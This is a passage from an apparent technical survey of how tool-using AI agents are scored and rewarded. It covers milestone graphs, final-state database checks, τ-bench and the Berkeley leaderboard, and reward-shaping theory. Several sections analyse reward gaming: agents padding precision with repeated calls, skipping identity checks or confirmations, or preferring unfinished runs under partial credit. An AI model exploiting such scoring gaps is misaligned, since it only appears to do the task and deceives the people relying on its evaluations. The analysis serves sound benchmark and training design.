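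A cut-off below 1 makes sense because even a perfectly good text rarely gets a full ROUGE-L score. But a cut-off of 0.55 on the average also lets an agent miss one milestone out of three or four, two out of five, or three out of seven, and any of them could be the one that mattered to the user. Run E fails with 0.5 and run G passes with 0.75, which some evaluators would accept. With three milestones, both pass with 0.67, and the success rate then includes a run in which Dana never hears from the user. It would be safer to allow some tolerance on the text and require every other milestone in full.

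Thresholds elsewhere range from lenient to strict. *AgencyBench* (2026), which scores long tasks against a rubric, passes a task at 60% of the marks. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) has a language model judge each subgoal from a short written note, and counts a conversation as successful only if the agent achieved all of them. It reports partial progress separately, as the best progress over several attempts. *ToolCallEvaluator*, part of Apple's current developer tools, similarly produces a strict result and a percentage from one pass over the agent's calls. It supports ordered and unordered expectations, and can also check for disallowed tools, much the same as minefields do. Reporting both numbers takes very little extra work and means readers don't have to rely on someone else's cut-off.

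Readers also need to know whether a reported number is a success rate or an average of raw scores. Hwang and colleagues give an average of 0.690 for the model gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, yet they report that it solved 70.5% of the scenarios in all three runs. A success rate averaged over the runs couldn't be lower than that, so the 0.690 must be an average of raw scores. For GPT-4.1, they report 0.724 where Li, Huang and colleagues report 0.633, on what should be the same test scenarios. The two groups used different models to play the user and reported results differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the threshold, but it is a reason to be wary of comparing ToolSandbox results across papers.

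### The cost of choosing milestones

Writing the graph takes more skill than recording one correct sequence of calls. Lu and colleagues used two specialists who knew the tools well. One started with simple requests that needed a single call and made them harder, for example by switching off Wi-Fi or leaving out a detail that the agent would have to ask for. The other played the agent, with only the information an agent would have, to check that the task was feasible and the milestones were right. They then tested several models on the scenarios in at least four rounds. Using one set of milestones for different phrasings of a request saved some labour. Even so, the researchers say the method is limited in how far it can scale because it requires deep knowledge and many iterations, especially for compulsory intermediate milestones.

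Those intermediate milestones can also require one particular route, as a reference solution does. Milestone 2 requires a call to `search_contacts`, so an agent that finds Dana's number in an old message gets 0.75, the same score as the agent that guessed it. The author can remove that milestone, but then the agent that guessed also gets full marks.

The benchmark's designers reduced this problem by choosing tools to suit the scoring. Each domain has a single search tool that accepts every possible search field, so an agent has only one way to search the contacts, for example. They also kept the number of tools small enough for the annotators to manage. A company testing an agent on its existing software usually can't do this, because its systems may have several ways to find a customer's phone number.

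Requiring a call is safer when the agent has no other source for the information. The tool that appears most often in ToolSandbox's milestones is `get_current_timestamp`, with 296 milestones. That seems reasonable, because a model can't know the time without being told. But if a developer puts the time in the agent's instructions, an agent that sensibly skips the call would lose marks.

Partial scores make some of this effort worthwhile when an agent fails. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o reached the maximum number of turns before it finished. Unlike a pass/fail score, the milestones showed that it had dealt with the disabled settings and requested the current location, so it failed because it was too slow, not because it was confused.

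### Subgoals, checkpoints and required writes

The idea of scoring intermediate progress was already in use before ToolSandbox. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, divided household tasks, games, web tasks and tool use into subgoals. To put a clean egg in the microwave, for instance, the agent has to open the fridge, take an egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. A pattern-matching program checks which subgoals a state satisfies, and the progress rate is the highest share reached in any state so far:

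*r*ₜ = max over *i* ≤ *t* of (1/*K*) Σ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ)

where *K* is the number of subgoals and *f* is 1 if state *s*ᵢ satisfies subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 if not. Read literally, the formula tests all the subgoals against the same state, so an agent might lose credit for opening the fridge when it shuts the door. ToolSandbox can match each milestone at a different moment. Both methods keep the best result, so neither takes marks away from an agent that spoils its work afterwards. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues drop the subgoals and measure how closely the current table resembles the finished one.

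The AgentBoard researchers avoided the question of order by editing about 5% of the problems so that every goal had just one sequence of subgoals. Agents could still take detours between subgoals. Dana's task would probably need a similar edit, perhaps starting with the service on, and would then no longer test whether the agent can recover from a failed send.

To check the measure, four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 runs for each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate was above 0.95 on every task. This is good evidence that the program measures what its designers meant by progress, but weaker evidence that a user would value that progress. Llama2-70b's results give some reason for doubt, since it reached an average progress rate of 48.3% on database-query tasks without completing any of them.

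Progress and success rates can rank models differently. On the same database tasks, CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% against 52.5%) but succeeded about half as often (13.3% against 25.0%). According to Ma and colleagues, the larger model often failed to issue the action that declares a task finished. They see it as an advantage that the progress rate reflects the model's ability at each step. That may suit a developer who wants to know where a model is weak, but the success rate is more useful for deciding whether to deploy it.

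*TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of workplace tasks, assigns points to its checkpoints. In a software task, programs check that the agent has copied the right code repository, built it and launched the server. For less structured work, a language model judges the result. Points let the task author state explicitly how much each step is worth. If the stored message were worth 8 points out of 10 and the lookup and the setting 1 each, run E would get 0.2 and run G 0.9. ToolSandbox weights all milestones equally, so an author can make an event count for more only by writing extra milestones for it. Weights matter even more if the score is used as a reward, because partial credit can change which behaviour earns the highest reward.

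Gaia2, which Meta built on its ARE platform, combines a graph with ARE's rule of checking only write calls. The graph contains the writes that the task requires, with arrows where one depends on another, so neither the order of independent writes nor the source of Dana's number matters. Gaia2 would presumably penalize the second text in run F and the Wi-Fi changes in run H, which the milestones above missed, but the guess in run G would pass.

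## Checking only the final state of the environment

A final-state check evaluates only the result, so the benchmark author doesn't have to list the acceptable routes to it or draw them as a graph. The author still has to describe an acceptable end state precisely, which benchmarks do in several ways.

### Equality with a target database

The strictest way to describe the required final state is with a complete copy of the database as it should be at the end. Yao and colleagues use this method in τ-bench, where the task creator records the write calls that solve the task. The program then replays those calls on a fresh copy of the starting database to produce the target. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training environment for voice agents, describes this replay step.

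In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle from a delivered order and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The target database differs from the starting one by a single return, and the agent's replies must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up anything along the way.

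Checking against a single target state works only if the task has one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't specify a payment method, the simulated customer might name one card in one run and another in the next, and two equally good runs would leave different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until they were sure only one outcome was possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never passed. Even so, of 40 failed GPT-4o runs they later read, four had failed because of a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instructions.

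The simulated customer can also cause the agent to fail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, reviewed conversations for mistakes by the language model that plays the customer. In 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones, the model made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. A final-state check counts these as failures by the agent.

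### The dispute over τ-bench

Lu and colleagues describe τ-bench differently. They write that it "requires agent action to match a single predetermined sequence" and does not let agents correct errors or take another route. If that were right, τ-bench would be a case of call matching.

The τ-bench paper (Yao et al.) defines its reward by comparing final database states, not calls, and explicitly allows the conversation and the read-only calls to vary. An agent that has to correct the addresses on two orders can start with either, since the database ends up the same. It can also make a call with a wrong order number, read the error and try again, because the failed call changes nothing. The mistaken belief that τ-bench matches trajectories may come from its task files, which store the task author's write calls in a field called "actions" that looks like a sequence to match.

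Lu and colleagues have a point about correcting errors, though. The shop lets an agent modify a pending order only once, and no tool reopens a cancelled order. An agent that gets one of these changes wrong can't repair it, so it has little choice about which write calls to make. It can still choose the sequence of those calls and everything else it does.

### Tests on what changed and what didn't

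A benchmark author who doesn't want to specify the whole final database can write separate tests on it instead. AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, works this way. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains agents on AppWorld, the apps have 457 functions and 101 database tables with data on about 100 fictional people. AppWorld's 750 tasks come with hand-written assertions about the final database, and a run must satisfy all of them to pass. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *CAREFUL-Bench* that these tests also catch unintended changes.

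Set notation shows how such tests relate to full equality. Let Δ be the set of differences between the starting state and the final state. The author chooses a set *N* of changes that the task needs and a set *P* of changes that it permits, and a run passes if

*N* ⊆ Δ ⊆ *P*

Requiring the final database to equal a target database is the special case in which *N* and *P* are the same. Without the condition on the right, the check tests only whether the agent achieved the goal, whatever else it did.

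The settings in between are useful when more than one ending is acceptable. Suppose an agent turns on cellular service, texts Dana, and then turns the service off again because it was off at the start. Some users would prefer this. A check for full equality with the reference's end state fails the run, because the reference leaves the service on. If the author puts one message to Dana in *N*, and both that message and the change to cellular service in *P*, the check passes either version and still fails a run that sends two messages.

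Writing the right-hand condition by hand requires the test's author to think of everything an agent might damage. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), who test agents on simulated business software, instead compute the differences over the entire state, so they can detect whether an agent changed or deleted an unrelated record. The test's author then has to list only the permitted changes, which are far fewer than the possible kinds of damage.

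### The Berkeley leaderboard's check after each turn

The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard combines the state with the results that tools returned. It has 200 conversations, each in four versions, and eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych read the checker's source code and found two main conditions, which the program tests after every user turn:

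1. Each service has the same public attributes as a duplicate on which the program has run the reference calls.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned in this turn is also among the results that the agent has received so far, in any order.

*Switchcraft* (2026), which describes software that chooses a model for each request, gives the same account. The source code also contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it.

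The condition on results covers requests that change nothing, such as a question about a share price, but it also brings back some of the rigidity of call matching. If the reference looks up Dana in the contacts and the agent finds her number in an old message, the agent fails because it never received the lookup's result.

Comparing only public attributes leaves out anything the programmer marked private. The file system's current folder is private, so an agent can move to the wrong folder without failing the check, unless a later call has a visible effect there.

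Because the program tests every turn, an agent can correct a mistake before it hands the conversation back to the user, but not afterwards. Corrections within a turn seem to be common. In the *Switchcraft* experiments, between 12% and 45% of correct turns, depending on the model, included at least one failed call, and exact call matching would presumably have rejected those turns. However, the test software required a tool call in every reply, which kept seven of the eight models calling tools up to the limit of 21 calls. Some of the failed calls may therefore have come after the work was done. Kimi-K2.5, which usually stopped by itself, had a failed call in 17.5% of its correct turns. A forced call that changed the state could also make a turn fail the check after the model had already solved it.

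### The five components of τ²-bench

τ²-bench adds a telecom company to the shop and the airline. A customer calls because mobile data isn't working, and the fault may be in the phone's settings, which the agent can't reach. The simulated customer has 30 tools of their own for checking and changing the phone, and the agent has to talk them through the repair. Comparing the company's database with a target would miss the repair, because the company's records don't show whether airplane mode is on.

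Fan and colleagues give the clearest statement of how τ²-bench scores a run. There are five components, each worth 0 or 1.

| Component | Scores 1 if | Why the company's database isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Database | It matches the database produced by the reference calls | – |
| Communicated information | The agent's replies contain every required string | Answering a question changes no record |
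| Required write calls | The agent made them with the right arguments | The final records don't show which calls produced them |
| User's device | It ends in the required condition, such as mobile data on | The fault may be on the customer's phone |
| Natural-language assertions | Statements such as "the agent confirmed the refund" are true | Only the conversation shows what the agent told the customer |

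Each task uses a subset *B* of these components, and the score is their product:

*R* = ∏ *r*ᴄ over all components *c* in *B*

The score is a product, so a single zero makes it zero. If a task requires the agent to tell the customer the refund amount, an agent that issues the right refund but leaves out the amount gets 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. A run that reaches the step limit also gets 0. Fan and colleagues use the same score to train agents.

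The definitions of the required calls differ slightly. Fan and colleagues mention only write calls, whereas Barres and colleagues test whether every call in the author's solution occurs in the run. The wider definition could cover a handover to a human colleague, which τ-bench lists among the tools that don't touch the database. Even when a handover is the correct outcome, it leaves the database in the same state as a refusal to help. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product for the Berkeley tasks, multiplying a check for a matching final state by a check that every essential call is present.

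A pass in the telecom domain guarantees less about side effects than a pass in retail, because the two domains check different components. In airline and retail, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a run passes only if both the database and the communicated information are right. In telecom, Barres and colleagues use only assertion functions, such as one that tests whether the phone's service status is "connected". This makes tasks easy to generate. They combined small faults, each with its own repair and tests, into 2,285 tasks, and used a program to verify that each was solved after all the repairs and not before. But an agent that fixes the connection and also changes an unrelated setting still passes unless an assertion covers that setting.

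### The eight runs

The next table scores the runs from the worked task in three ways. Whole-database equality compares the phone's databases and settings with the reference's end state. The goal-only check tests whether the messages database contains a text to Dana. The last column applies the Berkeley leaderboard's two conditions to the single user turn. As before, any reasonable wording of the text counts as a match.

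| Run | Whole-database equality | Goal only | State and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: as in the reference | pass | pass | pass |
| B: setting before lookup | pass | pass | pass |
| C: repeated lookup | pass | pass | pass |
| D: failed send, then recovery | pass | pass | pass |
| E: never sends | fail | fail | fail |
| F: sends twice | fail | pass | fail |
| G: guessed number | pass | pass | fail |
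| H: Wi-Fi off and on | pass | pass | pass |

Whole-database equality passes the four runs a sensible user would accept and fails the two they would reject. It separates D from F, which neither the call-matching rules nor the milestone graph did. The goal-only check misses the second text in F, but requiring exactly one message could fix that.

Run G fails the condition on results because the agent never looked Dana up. Run H passes all three checks, since the Wi-Fi is back on by the end.

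These results depend on excluding some details from the comparison. If sent messages have random identifiers, an exact comparison would fail run A. Differences in wording are a bigger problem. τ-bench mostly avoids them because its write tools take identifiers and fixed options, such as an order number and a payment method. Tasks that involve messages or notes need a looser comparison for those fields, as in ToolSandbox, and the task author has to decide how loose to make it.

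Run E receives the same failing score as a run in which the agent never started. τ-bench also gives no credit for partial work. In about a fifth of the GPT-4o failures that Yao and colleagues analysed, the agent had resolved only part of the request. One customer asked the agent to correct wrong addresses on all their orders, but it stopped after checking one order. When a task has several assertions, a benchmark could report the share that a run satisfied, but the benchmarks described here require all of them.

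### When order and repetition don't matter

A final-state check accepts a different order of calls only if the order makes no difference to the result. Write *T*ₐ(*s*) for the state that call *a* produces when the agent makes it in state *s*. Two calls *a* and *b* commute in state *s* if

*T*ᵦ(*T*ₐ(*s*)) = *T*ₐ(*T*ᵦ(*s*))

A successful lookup doesn't change the state, so runs A and B end in the same state whether the lookup comes before or after switching on the service. Calls that set alarms for different times also produce the same final state in either order, unless the clock app numbers the alarms as the agent creates them. In that case, the checking program has to ignore the numbers.

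The order of sending the text and switching on the service doesn't matter if the service is already on, but if it is off at the start, sending first fails. Anyone drawing a milestone graph has to know about this dependency and add an arrow for it. A final-state check needs no arrow, because the simulated phone won't send the text while the service is off. The check therefore fails an agent that tries to send the text, switches the service on only after the send has failed, and then stops, whereas the any-order rule passed that agent.

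Repeating a call is harmless to the final state if the call is read-only or idempotent, which in this notation means that

*T*ₐ(*T*ₐ(*s*)) = *T*ₐ(*s*)

Sending a text fails this condition, as run F shows. The `toggle_airplane_mode` tool in τ²-bench also fails it, because a customer who calls it twice restores the original setting.

It isn't always obvious which writes are idempotent. Kovalenko and Redchych tested all 128 functions in the Berkeley services by running them from many states and comparing the state before and after. They found 79 read-only functions and 49 writes, of which 16 were not idempotent. Deleting a file, creating a folder and cancelling an order were idempotent, because the second call fails and changes nothing, but copying a file was not. The `cd` command was idempotent when moving into a named subfolder but not when moving up to the parent folder. Because the researchers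 sampled states rather than testing every one, their results are evidence of idempotence, not proof.

Splitting one call into several can also change the result. The τ-bench shop accepts one exchange per delivered order, so the agent must put all the items to be exchanged into a single call. GPT-4o once submitted only the first of two items, and the customer could then no longer exchange the second. The difference was visible in the final database, though a person might have considered two small exchanges equivalent to one large one.

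### What the final state leaves out

The final state can't show whether the agent correctly answered a question, such as the request for Dana's number. τ-bench therefore searches the agent's replies for required strings. This passes an agent that guesses correctly, or one that mentions "54.04" without giving it as the refund, but fails an agent that rounds the refund to 54 dollars. The Berkeley leaderboard instead requires the lookup's result to appear in the output of the agent's tool calls, so it passes an agent that looks the number up and then misreports it.

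Skipping identity checks and confirmations is more serious. In τ-bench's retail domain, the tools that find a customer by email address, or by name and postcode, are read-only, so an agent that never checks the customer's identity can still leave the database in exactly the right state. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's pass rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% when they removed the shop's policy from its instructions. They suggest that the agent succeeds mostly by common sense. The drop may also be small partly because the score doesn't cover rules about procedure.

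τ²-bench can test such rules with natural-language assertions, but a program can't verify a sentence about a conversation by comparing records, so this normally takes a language model as judge. Another remedy is to build the rule into the tool. When an agent in τ-bench tries a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, so breaking the rule doesn't help the agent. The airline's baggage allowances have no such protection. Lu and colleagues, who leave confirmation and authentication out of ToolSandbox, suggest that the software around the agent could enforce confirmation. That would protect customers well, but a benchmark with such a safeguard no longer measures whether the agent would have asked without it.

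The Berkeley leaderboard penalizes agents for asking before they act. Its users follow a script and never answer questions, so an agent that asks before deleting a file makes no call in that turn and fails it. In the basic version of the conversations, 322 of the 734 turns have a reference solution that deletes something, sends a message, spends money or does something similar, and none of these solutions asks for confirmation first. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a scripted user who does reply, agreeing to an action if the reference includes it and otherwise refusing and repeating the request. A stricter version of their score also requires a "yes" before every destructive call.

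With this user, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 53.5% of the conversations instead of 49.1%. The gain came mainly from conversations in which the user had answered, and mostly from requests for clarification, since Haiku seldom asked for permission. Models that rarely ask questions scored about the same as before. In an early trial, the user agreed to optional extras that the agent offered after finishing, and the agent then did work that nobody had requested. Kovalenko and Redchych changed the user's script to ignore such offers.

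A final-state check also misses damage that the agent later repairs. An agent could delete a file and recreate it, or switch Wi-Fi off and on as in run H. Even a comparison of the full state before and after would miss both if the restored data are identical. The leaderboard catches such damage only if it lasts beyond the end of a turn. Two remedies are minefields and Meta's check of each write call. Kovalenko and Redchych offer a third for recorded runs. Their program replays the calls one at a time, takes a snapshot after each, and counts destructive calls that aren't in the reference and repeated writes that aren't idempotent.

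Someone has to decide which writes are destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych count those that delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. Their four annotators, two people and two language models, agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. For example, the people considered removing an empty folder destructive, but the models didn't. The researchers cautiously counted a function as destructive if any annotator had, which gave 24. Even under this rule, run H would probably pass, because switching Wi-Fi off meets none of their criteria.

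Comparing destructive calls with a reference also brings back the problem of alternative routes. If the reference moves a file and the agent instead copies it and deletes the original, the folders end up the same. This rule still counts the run as unsafe, because the delete call isn't in the reference.

A final-state check doesn't penalize wasted calls, so runs A and C get the same score. The benchmarks cap the length of a run, as τ-bench does at 30 actions by the agent, but a cap only stops the worst cases. It is better to report the waste separately. A language model rereads the conversation at every step, so an unnecessary call makes it process more text than the call itself contains. In the basic conversations, Kovalenko and Redchych found that steps beyond the reference accounted for between 2% and 28% of the text that 11 open models read.

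However, not every call beyond the reference is wasted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 459 extra read-only calls in those conversations, and Falcon3-3B, a much weaker model, made 492. But Falcon3-3B repeated a read 334 times when nothing had changed in between, while Sonnet never did. Sonnet's extra reads may well have been sensible checks before a change, which a careful user would gladly accept.

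## What each reward makes it optimal for an agent to do

Training might remove careful extra reads like Sonnet's or multiply wasteful ones, depending on how the reward treats a call that isn't in the reference. We can work out much of this without training an agent, by calculating which behaviour has the highest expected reward under each criterion. Training may stop well short of that behaviour, but the calculation shows the direction in which it pushes the agent.

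### The price of one more call

Take a run that would end with *m* calls, of which *k* match a reference of *n* calls, so that its F1 is 2*k* / (*m* + *n*). If the agent adds a call that has probability *p* of matching, the expected F1 becomes 2(*k* + *p*) / (*m* + *n* + 1). This is an improvement only if

*p* > *k* / (*m* + *n*)

which is half the F1 that the run would otherwise have had. An agent that would stop after looking up Dana's number and switching on the service has an F1 of 0.80, so it gains from another call if that call is more than 40% likely to match. The threshold never exceeds 50%, and it falls as the run gets worse. At an F1 of 0.2, any call with more than a one-in-ten chance of being in the reference is worth making. F1 therefore discourages speculative calls least in the runs that are going badly.

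Recall is *k* / *n*, so extra calls can't lower it. An agent rewarded only for recall does best to make every call that might match until the run reaches its limit. In one training experiment with chemistry tools, a recall reward did produce needless calls. An agent rewarded only for precision does best to make the one call it is surest of and then stop.

Under exact matching, an agent that makes a single extra call gets no reward. Suppose the service is off in 30% of the training tasks and the agent can't tell which. ToolSandbox has a tool that reports whether the service is on, but an agent that calls it loses the reward unless the reference calls it too. The best policy is to send the text immediately and fail the tasks where the service is off. A failed send already loses the reward, so the agent gains nothing by recovering. Under final-state checking, it can recover as in run D and pass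 every task.

Final-state checking also doesn't penalize extra read-only calls within the action limit, so an agent with any doubt about Dana's number does best to look it up. But a step that never affects the final state, such as asking a customer to confirm a return, adds no reward. The agent does better to skip the question if it might use up the last permitted action.

A variant of the worked task shows how much these incentives differ. The agent has switched on the service and found two contacts called Dana. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means the first one. One search of old messages would show which Dana is right, but the reference trajectory uses the right number without searching. The table gives the expected score of each choice, using ToolSandbox's four milestones and assuming that an additional message doesn't stop a milestone from matching.

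| What the agent does next | F1 | Recall | Exact order | Milestones | Whole-database equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the likelier Dana | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Searches old messages, then texts the right one | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Texts both | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Stops | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Most users would want the agent to search first, but only whole-database equality makes that the single best choice. Exact order favours guessing which Dana to text, and so does F1 whenever the agent is more than 57% sure. F1 also gives a harmless search the same score as a text to the wrong person, since each adds one unmatched call. Recall and the milestones don't distinguish the search from the wrong text either, although adding a minefield for texting the wrong Dana would fix the milestone score. An author who built the task around the two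 Danas would probably have put the search in the reference, and then F1 and exact order would favour searching too, but this helps only with checks the author thinks of.

Whole-database equality also has a weakness here, because it gives 0 both for stopping and for texting the wrong person. If the old messages don't help and the user doesn't answer questions, the agent does best to send the text even if it is only 5% sure of the recipient.

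### When partial credit misleads

Partial credit can make an agent less reckless, because it can then lose credit it has already earned. Suppose the author adds the minefield on texting the wrong Dana. An agent that stops before texting keeps 0.5 for its first two milestones. If it sends the text, it gets 1 for the right person and 0 for the wrong one, so it should send it only if its chance of texting the right person exceeds 0.5.

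Whether that is the right amount of caution depends on the harm. Doubling all three scores and subtracting 1 doesn't change which choice is best, and gives 1 for finishing, 0 for stopping and −1 for the minefield. Half marks for stopping therefore have the same effect as a penalty equal to the reward for success. If the agent had already reached 10 of 11 milestones, it would need a 91% chance of finishing safely to justify continuing, and the equivalent penalty would be 10 times the reward. That might suit a large payment but seems absurd for a brief Wi-Fi interruption. The size of the penalty depends on how many milestones the task's author wrote, which has little to do with the danger.

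Partial credit can also reward failure more than success. Suppose a task has 11 milestones, the last of which is the result the user wants. One agent reaches only the first 10 and scores 0.91. Another takes a shortcut to the result, skipping the first 10, and scores 0.09. An agent that can choose between these routes maximises its reward by never finishing the task. If these are the two runs in a GRPO group, the failed run gets an advantage of 1 and the successful run gets −1, so training makes the failure more likely.

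The problem is worse if the agent can collect the same credit repeatedly. A lecture from Brown University (2024) describes a robot footballer that earns a bonus for getting the ball, so it keeps touching the ball and never tries to score. Google Cloud's wording of precision has a similar flaw because it counts every call that also appears in the reference. An agent with three right calls and one wrong one has a precision of 0.75, but can raise it to 0.93 by repeating one of the right calls ten more times. ToolSandbox avoids the problem by crediting each milestone only once.

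### Rewards that depend on history

To credit a milestone only once, the scoring program must record when the agent reaches it. A final-state check needs no such record, except of the agent's replies if the task includes a question. Call matching and milestone graphs depend on the run's history, because the phone's final state doesn't show whether the agent looked Dana up or briefly switched Wi-Fi off. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state includes only the phone's databases and settings, a reward for looking up the number before sending isn't Markovian.

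In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) solve this with a device they first proposed in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. A labelling function identifies which relevant events have just happened, and the machine changes state and outputs a reward accordingly. In one example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office. The machine stays in its initial state until the robot gets the coffee. It then moves to another state, where it gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the machine ends the run with no reward.

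In another of their examples, the robot has to deliver both coffee and mail, which it can collect in either order. This machine has separate states for neither item, coffee only, mail only and both. The milestone graph for Dana's text has the same structure, with the lookup and the service in place of the coffee and the mail. For *n* independent milestones, the machine needs 2ⁿ states to record which ones the agent has reached. Four alarms need 16 states, compared with 24 separate references, and ten need 1,024 states, compared with over 3.6 million references.

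If the designer treats the machine's state as part of the environment state, the reward becomes Markovian and standard algorithms apply. An agent built on a language model usually has its earlier calls and their results in its context, so it may not need the machine as a memory. But it still lacks information about which events earn a reward, and designers need the machine's state to apply theorems about rewards for progress.

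A reward machine can't count without limit, so it can express F1 only if the length of a run is capped. The original machines also can't represent noisy rewards. A language-model judge that gives different verdicts on the same run would produce this kind of noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the machines to handle noisy rewards.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

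Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), which could be the share of milestones the agent has reached. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it gets a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less, while γ = 1 counts them in full.

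The subtraction stops the agent from gaining reward by going round in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back earn a net 1 point, so riding back and forth forever beats reaching the goal. With a potential, the step back also takes away the 3 points, so the two steps lose 2 points in total. Klassen quotes a 1998 report of this problem occurring in practice, in which an agent learning to ride towards a goal rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

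Adding up the bonuses shows why the method works and when it fails. Over a run of *N* steps, the intermediate potentials cancel. As Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows, this leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

where *s*₀ is the first state and *s*ₙ the last. The agent can't influence the potential of the first state, but its actions determine where it ends up. The designer must therefore set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because it reached the step limit. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless γ is very small (about 0.1 or less), the shaped reward favours the worthless ending.

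If ToolSandbox's average of milestones is used as a reward, the agent also keeps its credit for the milestones it reached when the run ends. With potential-based shaping and γ = 1, run E would instead receive 0.25 for the lookup, 0.25 for the service and −0.5 for stopping, for a total of 0. The shortcut would then score higher than the run that reached 10 of 11 milestones, because only the final result would affect the total.

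If γ = 1, the theorem also assumes that every run eventually ends. The potential must be a function of the state, so a potential based on milestones needs something like a reward machine to track them. Toro Icarte and colleagues assign potentials to the machine's states automatically. Ng and colleagues prove that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

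A more serious problem is that potential-based shaping does nothing for the usual form of GRPO. All the runs in a group start from the same state, so with γ = 1 the shaping adds the same constant to each run's total reward. Subtracting the group's average removes that constant and leaves every advantage unchanged, so eight failed runs that tied at 0 still tie. Shaping can speed up methods that credit each step separately.

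### Credit for steps that a shortcut makes unnecessary

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, keep partial credit for failed runs but count it differently. They take a list of points from one reference solution, such as the intermediate results of a proof, and work out which points are prerequisites for others. An agent gets credit for a point if it reaches that point or everything that depends on it, so reaching the goal earns credit for every point. In the task with 11 milestones, the shortcut now scores 11 out of 11, more than the failed run.

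One method splits each run into segments and rewards each segment for the number of points it adds. These rewards add up to the number of points at the end, which equals the maximum only if the agent has reached the goal. So if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, the best policies under this reward are the same as under a pass/fail reward.

That condition is hard for tool-using agents to meet. Suppose the best available strategies are one that finishes the task 80% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, and one that always reaches 10 of the 11 points but never finishes. Progressive point matching gives the second a higher expected reward, 0.91 against 0.80. No agent could meet the condition in the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench, because the simulated customer's mistakes sometimes make success impossible.

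Fu and colleagues also assume that an agent never loses progress, which is reasonable for a proof because a lemma stays proved. But an agent that works on databases can delete a reminder it has just created. To use the method there, a designer would have to check that earlier progress still holds at the end.

In Dana's task, the rule would give full marks to an agent that finds the number in an old message, whereas ToolSandbox gives that agent only 0.75. The rule would also give full marks to run G, because the delivered text makes the lookup unnecessary. That is fine if the lookup mattered only as a way to get the text delivered. A compulsory step, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund, needs a separate test, or the agent can skip it and still get credit.

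### Groups in which every run fails

The safest response to these problems might seem to be a pass/fail reward on the final state, with no partial credit at all. But on difficult tasks the agent may then have nothing to learn from. If it completes a task 5% of the time, the probability that all eight runs in a GRPO group fail is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so about two groups in three leave the model unchanged. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 92%, and at 20% it is 17%. Larger groups help, but at 5% it takes 14 runs to get a better-than-even chance of a single success. Researchers who train tool-using agents have measured such tasks without a learning signal, and they are common enough to matter.

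Pass/fail rewards give a weaker training signal on long tasks because agents complete fewer of them. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of ten-step tasks but only 4% of thirty-step tasks. Fu and colleagues analyse the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update, assuming that the agent reaches each of *n* points with probability *p* once it has the prerequisites. With a pass/fail reward, the ratio shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*^(*n*/2). With partial credit for the whole run, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If *p* is 0.9 and a task grows from 10 points to 100, the ratio falls by a factor of about 115 with the pass/fail reward and about 3 with partial credit.

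Their experiments on synthetic maths problems are consistent with this, though none involved agents acting on databases. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with each kind of reward, and a Gemini model judged which points the small model had reached. On the easiest problems, the pass/fail reward gave a success rate of 68%, slightly better than the 65% for progressive point matching with separate credit for each segment. On problems twice as long, the rates were 8% and 42%. On the longest, they were 9% and 19%, and partial credit for the whole run did no better than pass/fail.

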